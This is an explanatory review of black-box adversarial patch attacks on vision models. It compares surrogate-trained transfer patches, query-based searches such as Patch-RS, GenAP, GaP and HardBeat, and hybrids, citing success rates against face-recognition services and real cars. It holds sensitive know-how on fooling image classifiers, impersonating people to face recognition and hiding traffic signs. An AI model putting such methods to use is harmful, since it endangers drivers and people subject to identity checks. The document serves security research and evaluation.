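# Seeding Query-Based Adversarial Patch Search with Surrogate Models, Compared with Transfer-Only and Query-Only Attacks

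## Adversarial patches, surrogate models and query budgets

An adversarial patch is a small region of a picture whose pixels an attacker chooses in order to change an image-recognition model's output for the whole picture. It can be a printed sticker in front of a camera or a square pasted into a digital file. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) trained a sticker to work in any scene. When they put it on a table beside a banana, the classifier (a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) labelled the picture "toaster".

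To make a patch, an attacker needs information about the model under attack, called the victim model. An attacker with a full copy of the victim can compute how to change each pixel of the patch, but most attackers have no such copy. They can train the patch on surrogate models, which are other models they have full access to, and hope that it also works on the victim. Alternatively, they can send trial images to the victim and adjust the patch based on its outputs, or combine the two methods. Each trial image is a query, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may send.

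### The patch as a formula

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, describe a picture that carries a patch with a masking formula. With p for the patch, it reads

x_adv = (1 - A) * x + A * p

where x is the clean picture, p is an array of the same size that holds the attacker's colours, and the asterisk multiplies pixel by pixel. A is the mask, with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. Where A is 1, the attacker's pixel replaces the original one; where A is 0, the photograph stays as it was. So the mask sets the shape, size and position of the patch, and p sets its content.

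*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a patch of 50 by 50 pixels on an image of 224 by 224 in one of its attacks. The patch covers 2,500 of 50,176 pixels, just under 5% of the image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the attacker has 7,500 values to choose, compared with 150,528 for the whole image. Each value has 256 possible levels, so the number of possible patches has about 18,000 digits. The patch can also be placed in 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions.

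Much of the research on attacking models through their outputs concerns faint changes spread over the whole picture. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) cover only this kind of attack in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 attacks, and call it the most extensively studied setting. The attacker may alter every pixel, but the total change, measured as a distance between the altered image x_adv and the original x, must stay below a small bound. A patch attack instead changes only a few pixels but may give them any colour. Patch attacks borrow many search methods from the research on faint changes, and these methods do not always suit patches.

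### One patch for every picture, or one for each

A universal patch is meant to work on many unseen pictures, wherever in the picture it lands. Brown and colleagues define it as the patch that maximises an average:

p* = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(t | x_adv) ]

Here t is the class the attacker wants, and Pr(t | x_adv) is the probability the model assigns to it. E is the average over photographs x from a training set and over random patch positions; Brown and colleagues also rotate and rescale the patch at random. The attacker wants to increase the share of pictures the model classifies as t. That share changes in jumps, because each picture is either classified as t or not, so it gives no useful gradient. The logarithm of the probability rises smoothly as the patch improves, so the attacker maximizes its average instead.

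An image-specific patch is optimized for a single picture. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) tailor both the content and the location of the patch to each image, and regard the result as a stronger attack than a universal patch. However, the attacker must have the exact picture and repeat the search for each new one. Someone who leaves a sticker in a street does not know what the camera will see, and so needs a universal patch.

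Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim's top answer is the class t that the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the top answer is any wrong class. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 999 classes count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. Universal patches are usually targeted, whereas the image-specific patches of Rao and colleagues are untargeted, so comparisons between universal and image-specific results often involve different goals as well as different types of patch.

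### What the victim gives back

A company that sells image recognition as a cloud service keeps the model on its own machines. Customers upload a picture and receive labels or confidence scores. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks under these conditions black-box, meaning that the attacker can query the model but does not know how it works or how it was trained. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and its training.

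An attacker who holds the model can get the gradient from one backward pass through the network. The gradient is a list of slopes that shows which way to move each of the 7,500 numbers in the example. With access only to the model's outputs, the simplest way to estimate the gradient is to change one number at a time and measure how the score changes. That takes 7,501 queries for a single step on a single picture, and an attack needs many steps. Query-based attacks are therefore designed to make progress without the full gradient.

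Attackers can seldom query a model freely. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, list rate limits, fees and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion as reasons for a small query budget. They also describe two extremes: an attacker who can reach the victim only through a third party gets no queries before the final attempt, while the owner of a device containing an encrypted model can query it without limit but never see its parameters.

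How much an attacker learns from each query depends on what the victim model returns. With score feedback, the model returns confidence scores, which Croce and colleagues use to compute a margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is negative exactly when the model's answer is wrong. If a change to the patch lowers the margin from 0.92 to 0.89, the attacker keeps the change, even though the model's top answer is still correct.

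When an attacker sees only the victim model's top label, a patch that almost works gets the same reply as one that does nothing. Zheng and colleagues explain that attacks making faint changes to whole pictures get round this by starting from a picture that already fools the victim and moving it step by step towards the original, using one query at each step to check that the answer is still wrong. This method does not work for a patch of fixed size, because its pixels may take any colour and there is no distance to shrink. An attacker who wants a universal patch can partly replace the missing feedback by testing a candidate on thirty pictures and counting the wrong answers, which gives a rough score with 31 possible values but takes thirty queries per candidate.

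Many services fall between the two and return scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues note that this suits services with tens of thousands of labels. For an untargeted attack, the partial list is nearly as good as the full one. Targeted attacks are harder because the attacker sees no score for the target class t until it enters the list.

### Transfer, search, and both

Surrogates are useful because attacks transfer. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) defines transfer as the ability of a patch optimised against one or more models to work against different models. The surrogate's architecture can be quite different from the victim's, as long as both models do the same task. According to Suya and colleagues, how well a patch transfers depends on how similar the two models' decision boundaries are and on whether the patch exploits a general weakness rather than a quirk of the surrogate.

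A transfer-only attack relies entirely on this effect. To make the 50 by 50 patch, the attacker downloads several public classifiers with the victim's list of classes to use as surrogates. The attacker pastes the patch at random positions on training photographs, computes the gradient on every surrogate, and adjusts the patch's 7,500 numbers in the direction that improves the attack on all the surrogates together. The attacker repeats this for many rounds, which takes computing time but no queries, before trying the patch on the victim. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) treats this as a stricter condition than the one in which an attacker can query the victim repeatedly and read its labels.

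A query-only attack uses no surrogate model. The patch search in *Sparse-RS* starts with a square of randomly placed blocks of colour. At each step it changes a small block at random, pastes the new patch into the image and queries the victim model. It keeps the change if the margin improves and otherwise reverts it. The blocks shrink as the search goes on, so later steps make finer changes. For a universal patch, the attacker tests each candidate on a batch of thirty images and draws a new batch after every 10,000 queries to avoid overfitting the patch to one batch.

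A hybrid attack uses both surrogates and queries. In a seeded search, the attacker trains the patch on surrogates as before, then starts the query loop with that patch instead of the random blocks. The loop still searches over all 7,500 numbers, but its first candidate already fools other models.

A small-space search uses queries to tune a few settings, from which the surrogates compute the patch's pixels. In Wei and colleagues' attack on face recognition, the victim model's responses determine the weight of each surrogate in the joint gradient, the step size for the pixel updates, and the patch's two coordinates. With five surrogates, the queries would tune eight numbers. However, the search can reach only patches that some mixture of the surrogates would produce.

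### Two kinds of hybrid attack

Suya and colleagues divide hybrid attacks into two types. In the first, surrogates improve the query search. They can supply a better starting point, as in a seeded search, or a better space from which to draw trial changes. In the second, the attacker uses the victim's answers to retrain the surrogates, or to find the mixture of surrogates that best imitates the victim, and then relies on transfer from the improved set. Suya and colleagues note one exception, an attack that uses queries to pick the single most suitable surrogate from a collection.

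Seeded search clearly fits the first type. Small-space search does not fit neatly into either, because the weights that Wei and colleagues tune define both a search space of a few numbers and a mixture of surrogates fitted to the victim. Each description suggests a different reason the method might fail. The space may contain no good patch, or no weighting of the surrogates may imitate the victim.

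The first type does not require score feedback. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) makes a faint, universal, whole-image pattern on a surrogate and uses it to start a search that relies only on labels. The categories can also overlap, since Wei and colleagues also use the patch from their small-space search to start a conventional pixel search.

Recent work often uses the term "prior" for anything learned beforehand that guides the queries. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) lists both surrogates and generative models, which produce images, as sources of priors. CGAttack, one of the attacks it describes, learns a distribution of promising changes in advance, then keeps part of that distribution fixed for the new victim and updates the rest with queries. A generative model alone cannot stand in for the victim, so an attack that uses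 one without a surrogate classifier still counts as query-only.

### Reading a curve of success against budget

Researchers usually compare these strategies by success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, count an attempt as successful if the attack finds a working candidate within the query limit. A rate of this kind means little without its limit, so it helps to plot the rate for every limit at once. For N image-specific attempts, let q be the number of queries an attempt needed before its first success, and let it be infinite if the attempt never succeeded. The height of the curve at budget B is then

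S(B) = (number of attempts with q ≤ B) / N

This curve never falls. A transfer-only attack appears as a horizontal line because it doesn't use the budget. After one query, a seeded search has tested only its seed, so its curve starts at the success rate the same patch would reach by transfer alone. A query-only search starts at the success rate of a random patch, which is usually close to zero. The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in success rate at the same budget, and the horizontal gap is the number of extra queries the slower attack needs to reach the same success rate. Two curves can cross, in which case the better strategy depends on the budget.

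Papers often summarize the curve as an average number of queries. If failed attempts count as using the whole limit, as in *STROKE*, that average equals the area above the curve up to the limit. Raising the limit then raises the average for any attack that sometimes fails.

For a universal patch, the plot shows how well the patch from a single search of B queries works on pictures not used in that search. The curve can dip, because a patch may improve on its training batch while getting worse on other pictures. The search's queries are also shared among all the pictures the patch is applied to. A search of 100,000 queries averages 100 per picture if the patch is used on 1,000 pictures, while an image-specific attack needs a new search for each picture.

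Two curves are comparable only if the attacks had the same feedback, the same goal and the same patch size. Patch size differs more often than one might expect. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small patch and enlarges it whenever the search stalls, so some of the apparent query efficiency may come from the extra area. The paper therefore also reports the median number of queries multiplied by the median patch area. The attack targets object detectors, which locate and name several things in one picture. It succeeds if it lowers the detector's confidence in its original top object by at least 0.25 and to below 0.10, which is a different test from a changed label.

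The horizontal axis also leaves out work done before the first query, such as training a patch on five surrogates, which may take hours of computing. Suya and colleagues argue that evaluations should account for the attacker's local running time.

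## The case for using a surrogate-trained patch without any queries

An attacker who trains a patch entirely on surrogates never contacts the victim before the attack, and so needs no account, pays no fees and leaves no requests in the victim's logs. The method also suits systems that attackers can't send images to directly, such as a traffic-sign reader that takes pictures only from the car's own camera. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested transferred patches on such systems because car makers keep the software closed and no general method exists for reverse-engineering it. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, regard the setting without queries as the more realistic threat to face recognition, because attackers outside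 the laboratory can rarely get the victim's parameters or send it large numbers of queries.

A query search also fits the patch to one victim model, but cars passing a roadside patch may use different models. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which studies driving models that take both images and text as input, notes that an attacker who places a patch by the road is unlikely to know which model a vehicle uses. An attacker doesn't need that information if the patch transfers widely, and the same patch can be reused. Brown and colleagues point out that someone could make a patch offline and share it on the internet for others to print.

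### Training one patch on several models

Brown and colleagues tested this idea in 2017 by training one patch jointly on four ImageNet classifiers and trying it on a fifth held out of training, using 400 random images for each patch size. The patch transferred, and it worked far better than a photograph of a real toaster of the same size. However, it had to be much larger than the changes that fool one known model on one image. The five classifiers included VGG16 and VGG19, two versions of the same network, so holding out one left the other in training and made the test relatively easy. On a third-party phone app, the printed patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. *ImageNet-Patch* later used the same ensemble training to make its benchmark patches.

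Newer attacks keep this scheme and refine each step. They add up the losses of the n surrogates with weights. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, slightly simplified, the total is

L = w_1 * l_1 + w_2 * l_2 + ... + w_n * l_n, where the weights sum to 1

For an untargeted attack, l_i is one minus surrogate i's confidence in the correct answer. For a targeted attack, it is surrogate i's confidence in the class the attacker wants. The attacker changes the patch to increase L. This favours patterns that exploit a weakness the surrogates share, because they raise every term of the sum, while a pattern that exploits a quirk of one surrogate raises only one. The victim is more likely to have the shared weakness too.

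Without queries, the attacker must decide how to weight the surrogates without knowing what suits the victim. The simplest choice is equal weights. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts with equal weights, then in every round subtracts from each a small multiple of that surrogate's loss. The attack minimizes this loss, so the surrogates that the patch fools least lose the most weight. This keeps them from dominating the gradient, but it also means the patch is optimized less against them, and one of them may be the model that most resembles the victim.

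The next step turns the gradient of L into a change of the patch, with momentum:

g_new = m * g_old + gradient / (sum of the gradient's absolute values)

p_new = p_old + s * sign(g_new)

Here s is the step size and m sets how much of the earlier gradients the attacker keeps. The division gives each round the same influence, however steep the loss. Momentum helps transfer because attacks that only follow the current gradient for many rounds tend to overfit the surrogate's architecture, as Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) recall in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. In the running sum, a direction that appears in only one round, perhaps because of a small bump in the surrogate's loss, fades, while directions that recur build up and are more likely to work on another model.

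The attacker averages over images, positions and transformations by drawing a new image, position, rotation and scale in each round. The patch then cannot rely on one background or one particular alignment with the surrogate's pixel grid. As a shortcut, Xiao and colleagues also blur the gradient before each step, which approximates an average over many small shifts of the image.

Random transformations and blurring help surrogate-trained patches transfer on average, but not for every pair of models. In tests on face verification, where a model decides whether two photos show the same person, the patches were shaped like eyeglass frames. The attacker tries either to stop the model from matching two photos of the same person (dodging, which is untargeted) or to pass for a chosen person (impersonation, which is targeted). With the recognition model ArcFace as the only surrogate, the two techniques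 raised dodging success on another model, CosFace, from 18% to about 30%. But with CosFace as the surrogate and a third model, FaceNet, as the victim, they lowered success from 69.5% to about 49%.

The surrogate's training also affects transfer. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which makes universal patches for robot-control models, builds on a finding that attacks on image classifiers transfer much better from surrogates with some built-in resistance to attack. Retraining a large robot model to have this resistance would take a lot of compute, so the attack instead adds an invisible change to each training picture that counteracts the patch, then optimises the patch to work despite that change.

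### GenAP and the problem of overfitting

Xiao and colleagues found two signs that their pixel-by-pixel patches still fitted the surrogate, ArcFace, too closely. Starting an impersonation attack from the target's face instead of the attacker's own, with nothing else changed, raised success on CosFace from about 37% to 50%. They also limited how far each pixel could move from its original value. Transfer improved as they relaxed the limit to around 40 out of 255, then got worse because the extra range only helped fit the patch to ArcFace.

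Their solution, GenAP, gives up direct control of the pixels. It uses a generative model, StyleGAN2, that has learned to produce realistic photos of faces from a list of numbers called a latent vector. The attacker begins with a random latent vector s, generates a face h(s), cuts out the eyeglass-frame region and pastes it onto the attacker's photo. The gradient of the surrogate's loss then shows how to change s, and the attacker repeats the process:

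maximise L over s, with p = h(s)

The patch can only look like part of a face. Different face-recognition models respond to facial features in related ways, so Xiao and colleagues expected the patch's effect to depend less on the surrogate.

They checked this by changing the generator's training images. With a StyleGAN2 trained on pictures of cars, impersonation succeeded 98.5% of the time on ArcFace but only 9.5% of the time on CosFace. With the same architecture trained on faces, the rates were 100% and 58%. Both generators had equally few numbers to tune, so the improvement came from the face content.

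The table shows success rates for patches made using only ArcFace, measured on 400 photo pairs for each type of attack. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services, and their results date from 2021. "Cut-out" means the eye region of the target person's photo, pasted on without optimisation.

| Victim | Dodging: pixels | Dodging: GenAP | Impersonation: cut-out | Impersonation: pixels | Impersonation: GenAP |
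|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 29.8% | 61.0% | 37.0% | 49.8% | 58.3% |
| FaceNet | 70.5% | 93.8% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 46.3% |
| Face++ | 16.3% | 79.8% | 24.3% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| Aliyun | 73.5% | 99.0% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 17.0% |

For dodging, GenAP is a large improvement over pixel optimisation. For impersonation it gains 8 to 12 points, but pixel optimisation did no better on the two commercial services than pasting in a photo of the target's eyes. GenAP's results also depend on the surrogate. With FaceNet, it did slightly worse than pixel optimisation at impersonation on ArcFace, with 27.5% against 30%. In a printed test with one volunteer and three target people, GenAP gave higher similarity to the target than pixel optimisation in five of six comparisons, but Xiao and colleagues report no success rates for that test. Wei and colleagues later measured GenAP's success rates without queries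 at 56.5% to 58.5% for dodging and 24% to 29% for impersonation.

### GaP: queries to the surrogate only

An attacker can train a patch on a surrogate without using its gradients. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, search for a patch by querying a model they can use freely, then test it on models they have not queried. The attack still counts as transfer-only because the victim receives no queries. The patch, called GaP, is a grey rectangle worn on the forehead and meant for dodging.

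The search starts from a blank patch. In each round it generates a batch of soft-edged elliptical blobs with random size, position and brightness, adds each one separately to the current patch, and uses ArcFace to measure how similar the patched face is to a clean photo of the same person. It keeps the blob that lowers the similarity most. The search designs only the left half of the patch and mirrors it, which halves the number of choices. It periodically restarts from a blank patch, saving the best one so far. A round takes about 32 queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues give the total as about 10,000 queries in one place and 20,000 in another. At the 20 requests per minute they list for the free tier of Microsoft's face service, 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours, whereas a local copy of ArcFace has no such limit.

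On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photos, GaP succeeded on 80.7% of pairs with ArcFace, 86.4% with FaceNet and 98.9% with SphereFace. Surprisingly, it did better on the two models it was not designed for. The baselines explain much of this, because FaceNet is easier to disturb by covering the forehead. A forehead cut from another person's photo, with no optimisation, fooled FaceNet 68.2% of the time but ArcFace only 5.7% of the time. The search therefore added 75 points on ArcFace and 18 on FaceNet.

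This matters for any measure that compares victims with surrogates. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* has a similar design and uses about 6,000 queries to an accessible driving model for each patch. It measures transfer by dividing success on the other model by success on the original one. GaP would score 1.07 on FaceNet by that measure, mostly because FaceNet is easy to attack, not because the patch transfers perfectly.

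Restricting the search to mirror-symmetric patches without colour also helped. When Kaznacheev and colleagues allowed colour, success fell to 70.1% on ArcFace and 58.2% on FaceNet. When they dropped the mirror symmetry, it fell to 65.4% and 68.5%. They then filmed ten people wearing the printed patch, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. They did not test commercial services or models with a very different architecture.

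### Patches on systems the attacker has never seen

Transfer looks less effective in tests on real products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed consistent success against one commercial car. Wang and colleagues tested more widely, using stop signs and 25 mph signs on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They rebuilt three published attacks that make a detector miss a sign, trained the patches on two public detectors and drove past each sign three times. Of 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run. The other two succeeded in every run, both with the stop sign and against the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, while one of the two successful combinations used an attack with a published rate of 18.9%.

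Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least 60 seconds after it disappeared, until the car passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, the patch must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. A patch that has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments would work at all ten only 35% of the time. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that was fooled twice had it. The commercial detectors probably also differ from the surrogates.

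An attack can also fail because the system finds and crops the face with a separate detector, which the attacker may not know. Croft and colleagues made faint changes to 3,000 photos using one of seven detectors and tested them with the others, keeping the recognition model the same. In the worst cases, success fell from 100% to 22%, but it barely fell between detectors that crop faces in similar ways. When they trained the changes on a random mix of detectors and resizing methods, one attack's success rate rose from 66% to 90% on the detector that had reduced it most. They did not study patches, which have stronger colours and may suffer less, but the remedy is the same kind of averaging that patch attacks already use for position and scale.

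Transfer seems to depend heavily on how similar the surrogate and victim are. *Beyond Crash* (2026) moved a patch from one driving model to another that used the same network to extract visual features, and success stayed at 100% on one of its two measures. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no transfer between models that label every pixel of a street scene. A patch trained on one model cut that model's score from 0.90 to 0.79, but the other models scored about the same as they did with a patch of random noise. Each of these patches was trained on a single surrogate, so an ensemble might still do better. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made on convolutional detectors also work on vision transformers, which split a picture into tiles and compare them with one another. It did not compare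 these patches with random noise patches, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the picture.

### Targeted attacks and better ensembles

The main objection to transfer-only attacks is that they are weak when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. With the same surrogate, GenAP fooled Aliyun 99% of the time for dodging and 17% for impersonation. An untargeted patch succeeds if it disrupts any feature the victim model relies on. A targeted patch must also make the victim interpret the new pattern as the surrogate does, and models differ more in how they do that.

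Defenders of transfer-only attacks reply that better ensembles narrow the gap. GenAP's figures come from one surrogate at a time, so there is room for improvement. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) claims consistently high targeted success on both convolutional networks and transformers, without tuning to the victim model. But its generator needs the image being attacked as input, so the result does not carry over to a sticker that must work on unseen scenes.

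Results still vary widely between victims when patches are trained on large ensembles. *CAAP* (2026) trained patches for palmprint recognition on six models and tested them on a seventh. A standard gradient-trained patch scored from 7.17 to 62.41, depending on the victim. *CAAP*'s own patches transferred better overall.

More elaborate ways of combining surrogates have not helped much either. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compared three ensemble attacks that make faint changes to the whole picture, all using the same four convolutional surrogates. The basic method succeeded more than 99% of the time on each surrogate but only 32% to 68% of the time on four transformer-based models. The two newer methods averaged 66.2% and 43.9%, against 66.8% for the basic method. An attacker would probably gain more by adding a transformer to the surrogates than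 by combining four convolutional networks more cleverly, but that comparison did not test this because it kept the four surrogates fixed.

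## The case for searching by queries alone

A query-only attacker optimises the patch on the victim itself, so the patch never has to transfer. The attacker doesn't need to guess the victim's architecture, find other models with the same list of classes or obtain the victim's training data. An image-specific search needs only the image under attack. A universal search needs some sample images, but two of the attacks below used only 100 and about 300. If the patch fails, the attacker can use more queries to improve the best one so far, whereas a transfer-only attacker has to start again with other surrogates.

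*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) both list gradient estimation and random search as two common ways to use the victim's scores.

### Estimating the gradient from pairs of queries

Measuring the slope of each pixel value separately costs thousands of queries for one step. Gradient estimation instead changes all the values at once, in a random direction u, and compares the victim's scores on either side of the current patch p:

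g = sum over m random directions of [L(p + c * u) - L(p - c * u)] / (2c) * u

L is a loss the attacker wants to lower, such as the margin, and c is a small number that sets how far the patch moves for the test. Each direction takes two queries. Suppose the loss is 0.90 on the plus side and 0.94 on the minus side, with c at 0.1. The fraction is then -0.2, so this direction adds -0.2 * u to g. The attacker subtracts g from the patch, which moves it towards the side with the lower loss. Over many random directions, the parts of u unrelated to the slope cancel out, and g comes to point in the direction of the true gradient.

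The gradient estimate is poor when it uses few random directions. Croce and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 patch, which has 1,200 values, using five directions per step. An estimate from five random directions is about 86 degrees from the true gradient, and at 90 degrees it would carry no information. They partly made up for this by adding each new estimate to the previous one. Each step still took 11 queries, ten for the estimate and one to test a new position, so a limit of 10,000 queries allowed only about 900 steps.

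ZO-AdaMM is a refinement that keeps running averages of the estimated gradient and of its square, which smooths out the noise and adjusts the step for each pixel. Kumar, Gupta and Buduru (2024), in *BB-PATCH*, used it to make universal untargeted patches. On ImageNet, the patch made by querying ResNet50 cut that model's accuracy from 68.0% to 34.2%, and patches made by querying two other classifiers cut theirs to about 36%. The ResNet50 patch also cut the accuracy of the other two to about 34%, although its search never queried them. A patch that does the same damage to every model may work largely by covering part of the picture. Comparing it with a patch of random noise would help test this, but *BB-PATCH* compares it with a white-box universal patch instead.

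### Random search

Random search does without the gradient. It is the method behind the *Sparse-RS* patch search described earlier, and its rule is

p_new = p + d if L(p + d) < L(p), otherwise p

where d is the proposed change. Each proposal costs one query, so 10,000 queries test 10,000 candidates.

The search's success depends mostly on which changes it proposes. In Patch-RS, the version Croce and colleagues designed for patches, four out of five queries in an untargeted attack test new pixels and the fifth tests a new position. At first the patch can move by up to three quarters of the image's width, and this range shrinks to zero by the end. Each pixel change fills a square with one of the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each off or at full strength. On a 20 by 20 patch, the first squares are about 13 pixels wide and the last are a single pixel. Extreme colours suit a patch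 because nothing limits how far its pixels may change, and larger changes usually lower the loss faster.

The starting pattern also affects how many queries an attack needs. An earlier attack that makes faint changes began with vertical stripes. When Croce and colleagues replaced the stripes with randomly placed squares, the median on the classifier VGG fell from 533 queries to 429.

They also explain, for a simpler problem, how random search can succeed with fewer queries than it takes to measure every slope. The model is linear, each of its d inputs is either on or off, and the attacker may switch on k of them. Measuring the weight of every input takes about d queries. Random search swaps one chosen input for another and keeps the swap if the loss falls. If any k inputs from the m most useful ones will do, the average number of queries is below

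(d - k) * k * (ln k + 2) / (m - k)

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. With k = 150 and m = 15,000, so that any input in the top tenth is good enough, the bound is about 10,600 queries, or 7% of the number needed to measure every value. With m = 500, random search would need more queries than measuring every value. Random search therefore saves queries when many different solutions are acceptable. This is only a guide for patches, because neural networks aren't linear and a patch's pixels must be adjacent.

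### Universal patches and the meaning of a query

Croce and colleagues compared these methods on targeted universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels. They attacked VGG and ResNet, two standard convolutional classifiers, using each as the surrogate for the other in the transfer-only attacks. PGD takes repeated gradient steps on the surrogate, and MI-FGSM adds the momentum described earlier. They made patches for ten target classes, pasted each at 100 random positions in 500 pictures and averaged the success rates.

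| Attack | Victim VGG | Victim ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, PGD | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Transfer, MI-FGSM | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Queries, PGD with estimated gradients | 35.1% | 15.5% |
| Queries, ZO-AdaMM | 45.8% | 6.0% |
| Queries, Patch-RS | 70.8% | 30.4% |

The paper gives the query attacks a budget of 100,000 queries. According to its appendix, each query pastes the candidate patch into 30 pictures and runs the classifier on all of them, so using the full budget for one patch means running the victim model on three million pictures. ZO-AdaMM's queries are counted the same way, so the comparison with Patch-RS is fair, but a service that charges per picture would count thirty times as many queries.

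The search uses ten batches. The images and patch positions stay fixed within each batch, so a drop in the loss comes from the change to the patch and not from easier images.

The gap between 3.3% and 70.8% is large, but the transfer attack in this test is weak. It uses a single surrogate of a different architecture, whereas defenders of transfer attacks would recommend an ensemble. The ResNet patch did work on its own model, succeeding on 94.9% of unseen pictures. The test shows that queries beat one badly matched surrogate, but it doesn't compare them with several good ones.

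Patch-RS also depends heavily on the victim and the target class. On ResNet it reached 92.5% for "digital clock" and 0.0% for "colobus", and without the clock the average drops from 30.4% to 23.5%. On VGG, three runs for "butcher shop" averaged 44.1%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Good patches exist for the hard classes. An attacker with ResNet's own gradients averaged 94.9% over ten classes, apparently the same ones, which is possible only if every class reaches at least 49%. So the search seems to have missed an effective colobus patch. An attacker who searches by queries doesn't have to guess the architecture, but the architecture still affects how well the search works.

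### Patches for a single picture

In the image-specific tests, each query is one picture submitted to the victim model. Croce and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures. They allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted patches of 20 by 20 pixels (0.8% of the image) and 50,000 for targeted patches of 40 by 40 pixels (3.2%). The white-box rows use the same kind of attack as the estimated-gradient rows, but with the victim's true gradients.

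| Attack | VGG: success | VGG: mean / median queries | ResNet: success | ResNet: mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, estimated gradients | 55.1% | 5,879 / 7,230 | 40.6% | 6,870 / 10,000 |
| Untargeted, Patch-RS | 87.8% | 2,160 / 429 | 79.5% | 2,808 / 438 |
| Untargeted, white-box | 98.3% | | 82.2% | |
| Targeted, estimated gradients | 23.9% | 44,134 / 50,000 | 18.4% | 45,370 / 50,000 |
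| Targeted, Patch-RS | 72.7% | 22,912 / 14,407 | 55.6% | 30,290 / 34,775 |
| Targeted, white-box | 99.4% | | 94.8% | |

On ResNet, untargeted Patch-RS came within three points of the white-box attack. Mean query counts are much higher than the medians because failed attempts count as using the full limit. On VGG, 12.2% of untargeted attempts failed, which accounts for about 1,220 of the average 2,160 queries. Successful attempts averaged about 1,070. The median query count for targeted attacks on VGG was more than thirty times that for untargeted ones, even though the targeted patch had four times the area.

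An older query attack, TPA, did worse, with 46% to 49% untargeted success and 5% to 6% targeted. It uses reinforcement learning to choose textures from a prepared collection, which comes from ImageNet's training images according to *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023), so TPA still needs training data.

These results date from 2022, but Patch-RS is still a standard baseline. In 2026, Gupta and colleagues compared their own attack with it on ResNet-50, changing about 1% and 2% of the image, and reported high success within a few thousand queries. They took the baseline figures from an earlier paper in one comparison and reran the attacks under matching conditions in another.

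### HardBeat: searching with labels only

Random search does badly when the victim returns only its top label. Tao, An and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, built an attack called HardBeat for this case. Each patch is meant to make the classifier label pictures of one source class as one target class, such as frogs as birds. This is easier than making the universal patches above, which had to work on pictures of every class. The patch is 7 by 7 pixels on a picture of 32 by 32, so it has only 147 values but covers 4.79% of the picture. The attacker has 100 pictures of the source class and 50,000 queries (25,000 for traffic signs).

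HardBeat first tries random positions and colours, mostly extreme ones, and keeps the combination that gives the target label on the most pictures. It then fixes the position and improves the colours by estimating a direction from labels. For each picture, it adds several random noise patterns to the patch and queries the victim once with each. A version scores y = 1 if the victim answers with the target class and y = -1 otherwise. If w is the average score and h is the change that a version makes to the picture, the estimated direction is

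average over the versions of (y - w) * h

HardBeat moves the patch towards noise that did better than average and away from noise that did worse. If every version gets the same result, the formula comes to zero, so HardBeat instead moves the patch towards the average noise if all versions succeeded and away from it if all failed.

The directions for different pictures often cancel out when the attacker averages them. HardBeat therefore gives more weight to pictures whose score has improved since the last step, and less to pictures on which the patch already fools the model every time. For the pair cat to dog, this raised success from 20.9% to 80.1%. Many steps also start from one of the four best patches so far. HardBeat sometimes blends that patch with a similar one that also scored well, because a better patch may lie between two good ones. Tao and colleagues found that the number of class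 pairs above 50% success on one model fell from 25 to 9 without the weighting, and from 25 to 14 without the blending.

All three datasets have ten classes, so each has 90 possible class pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs reached each success rate on models the researchers ran themselves.

| Dataset and victim | Above 90% | Above 50% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos), ResNet18 | 7 | 25 | 60 |
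| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 12 | 26 | 48 |
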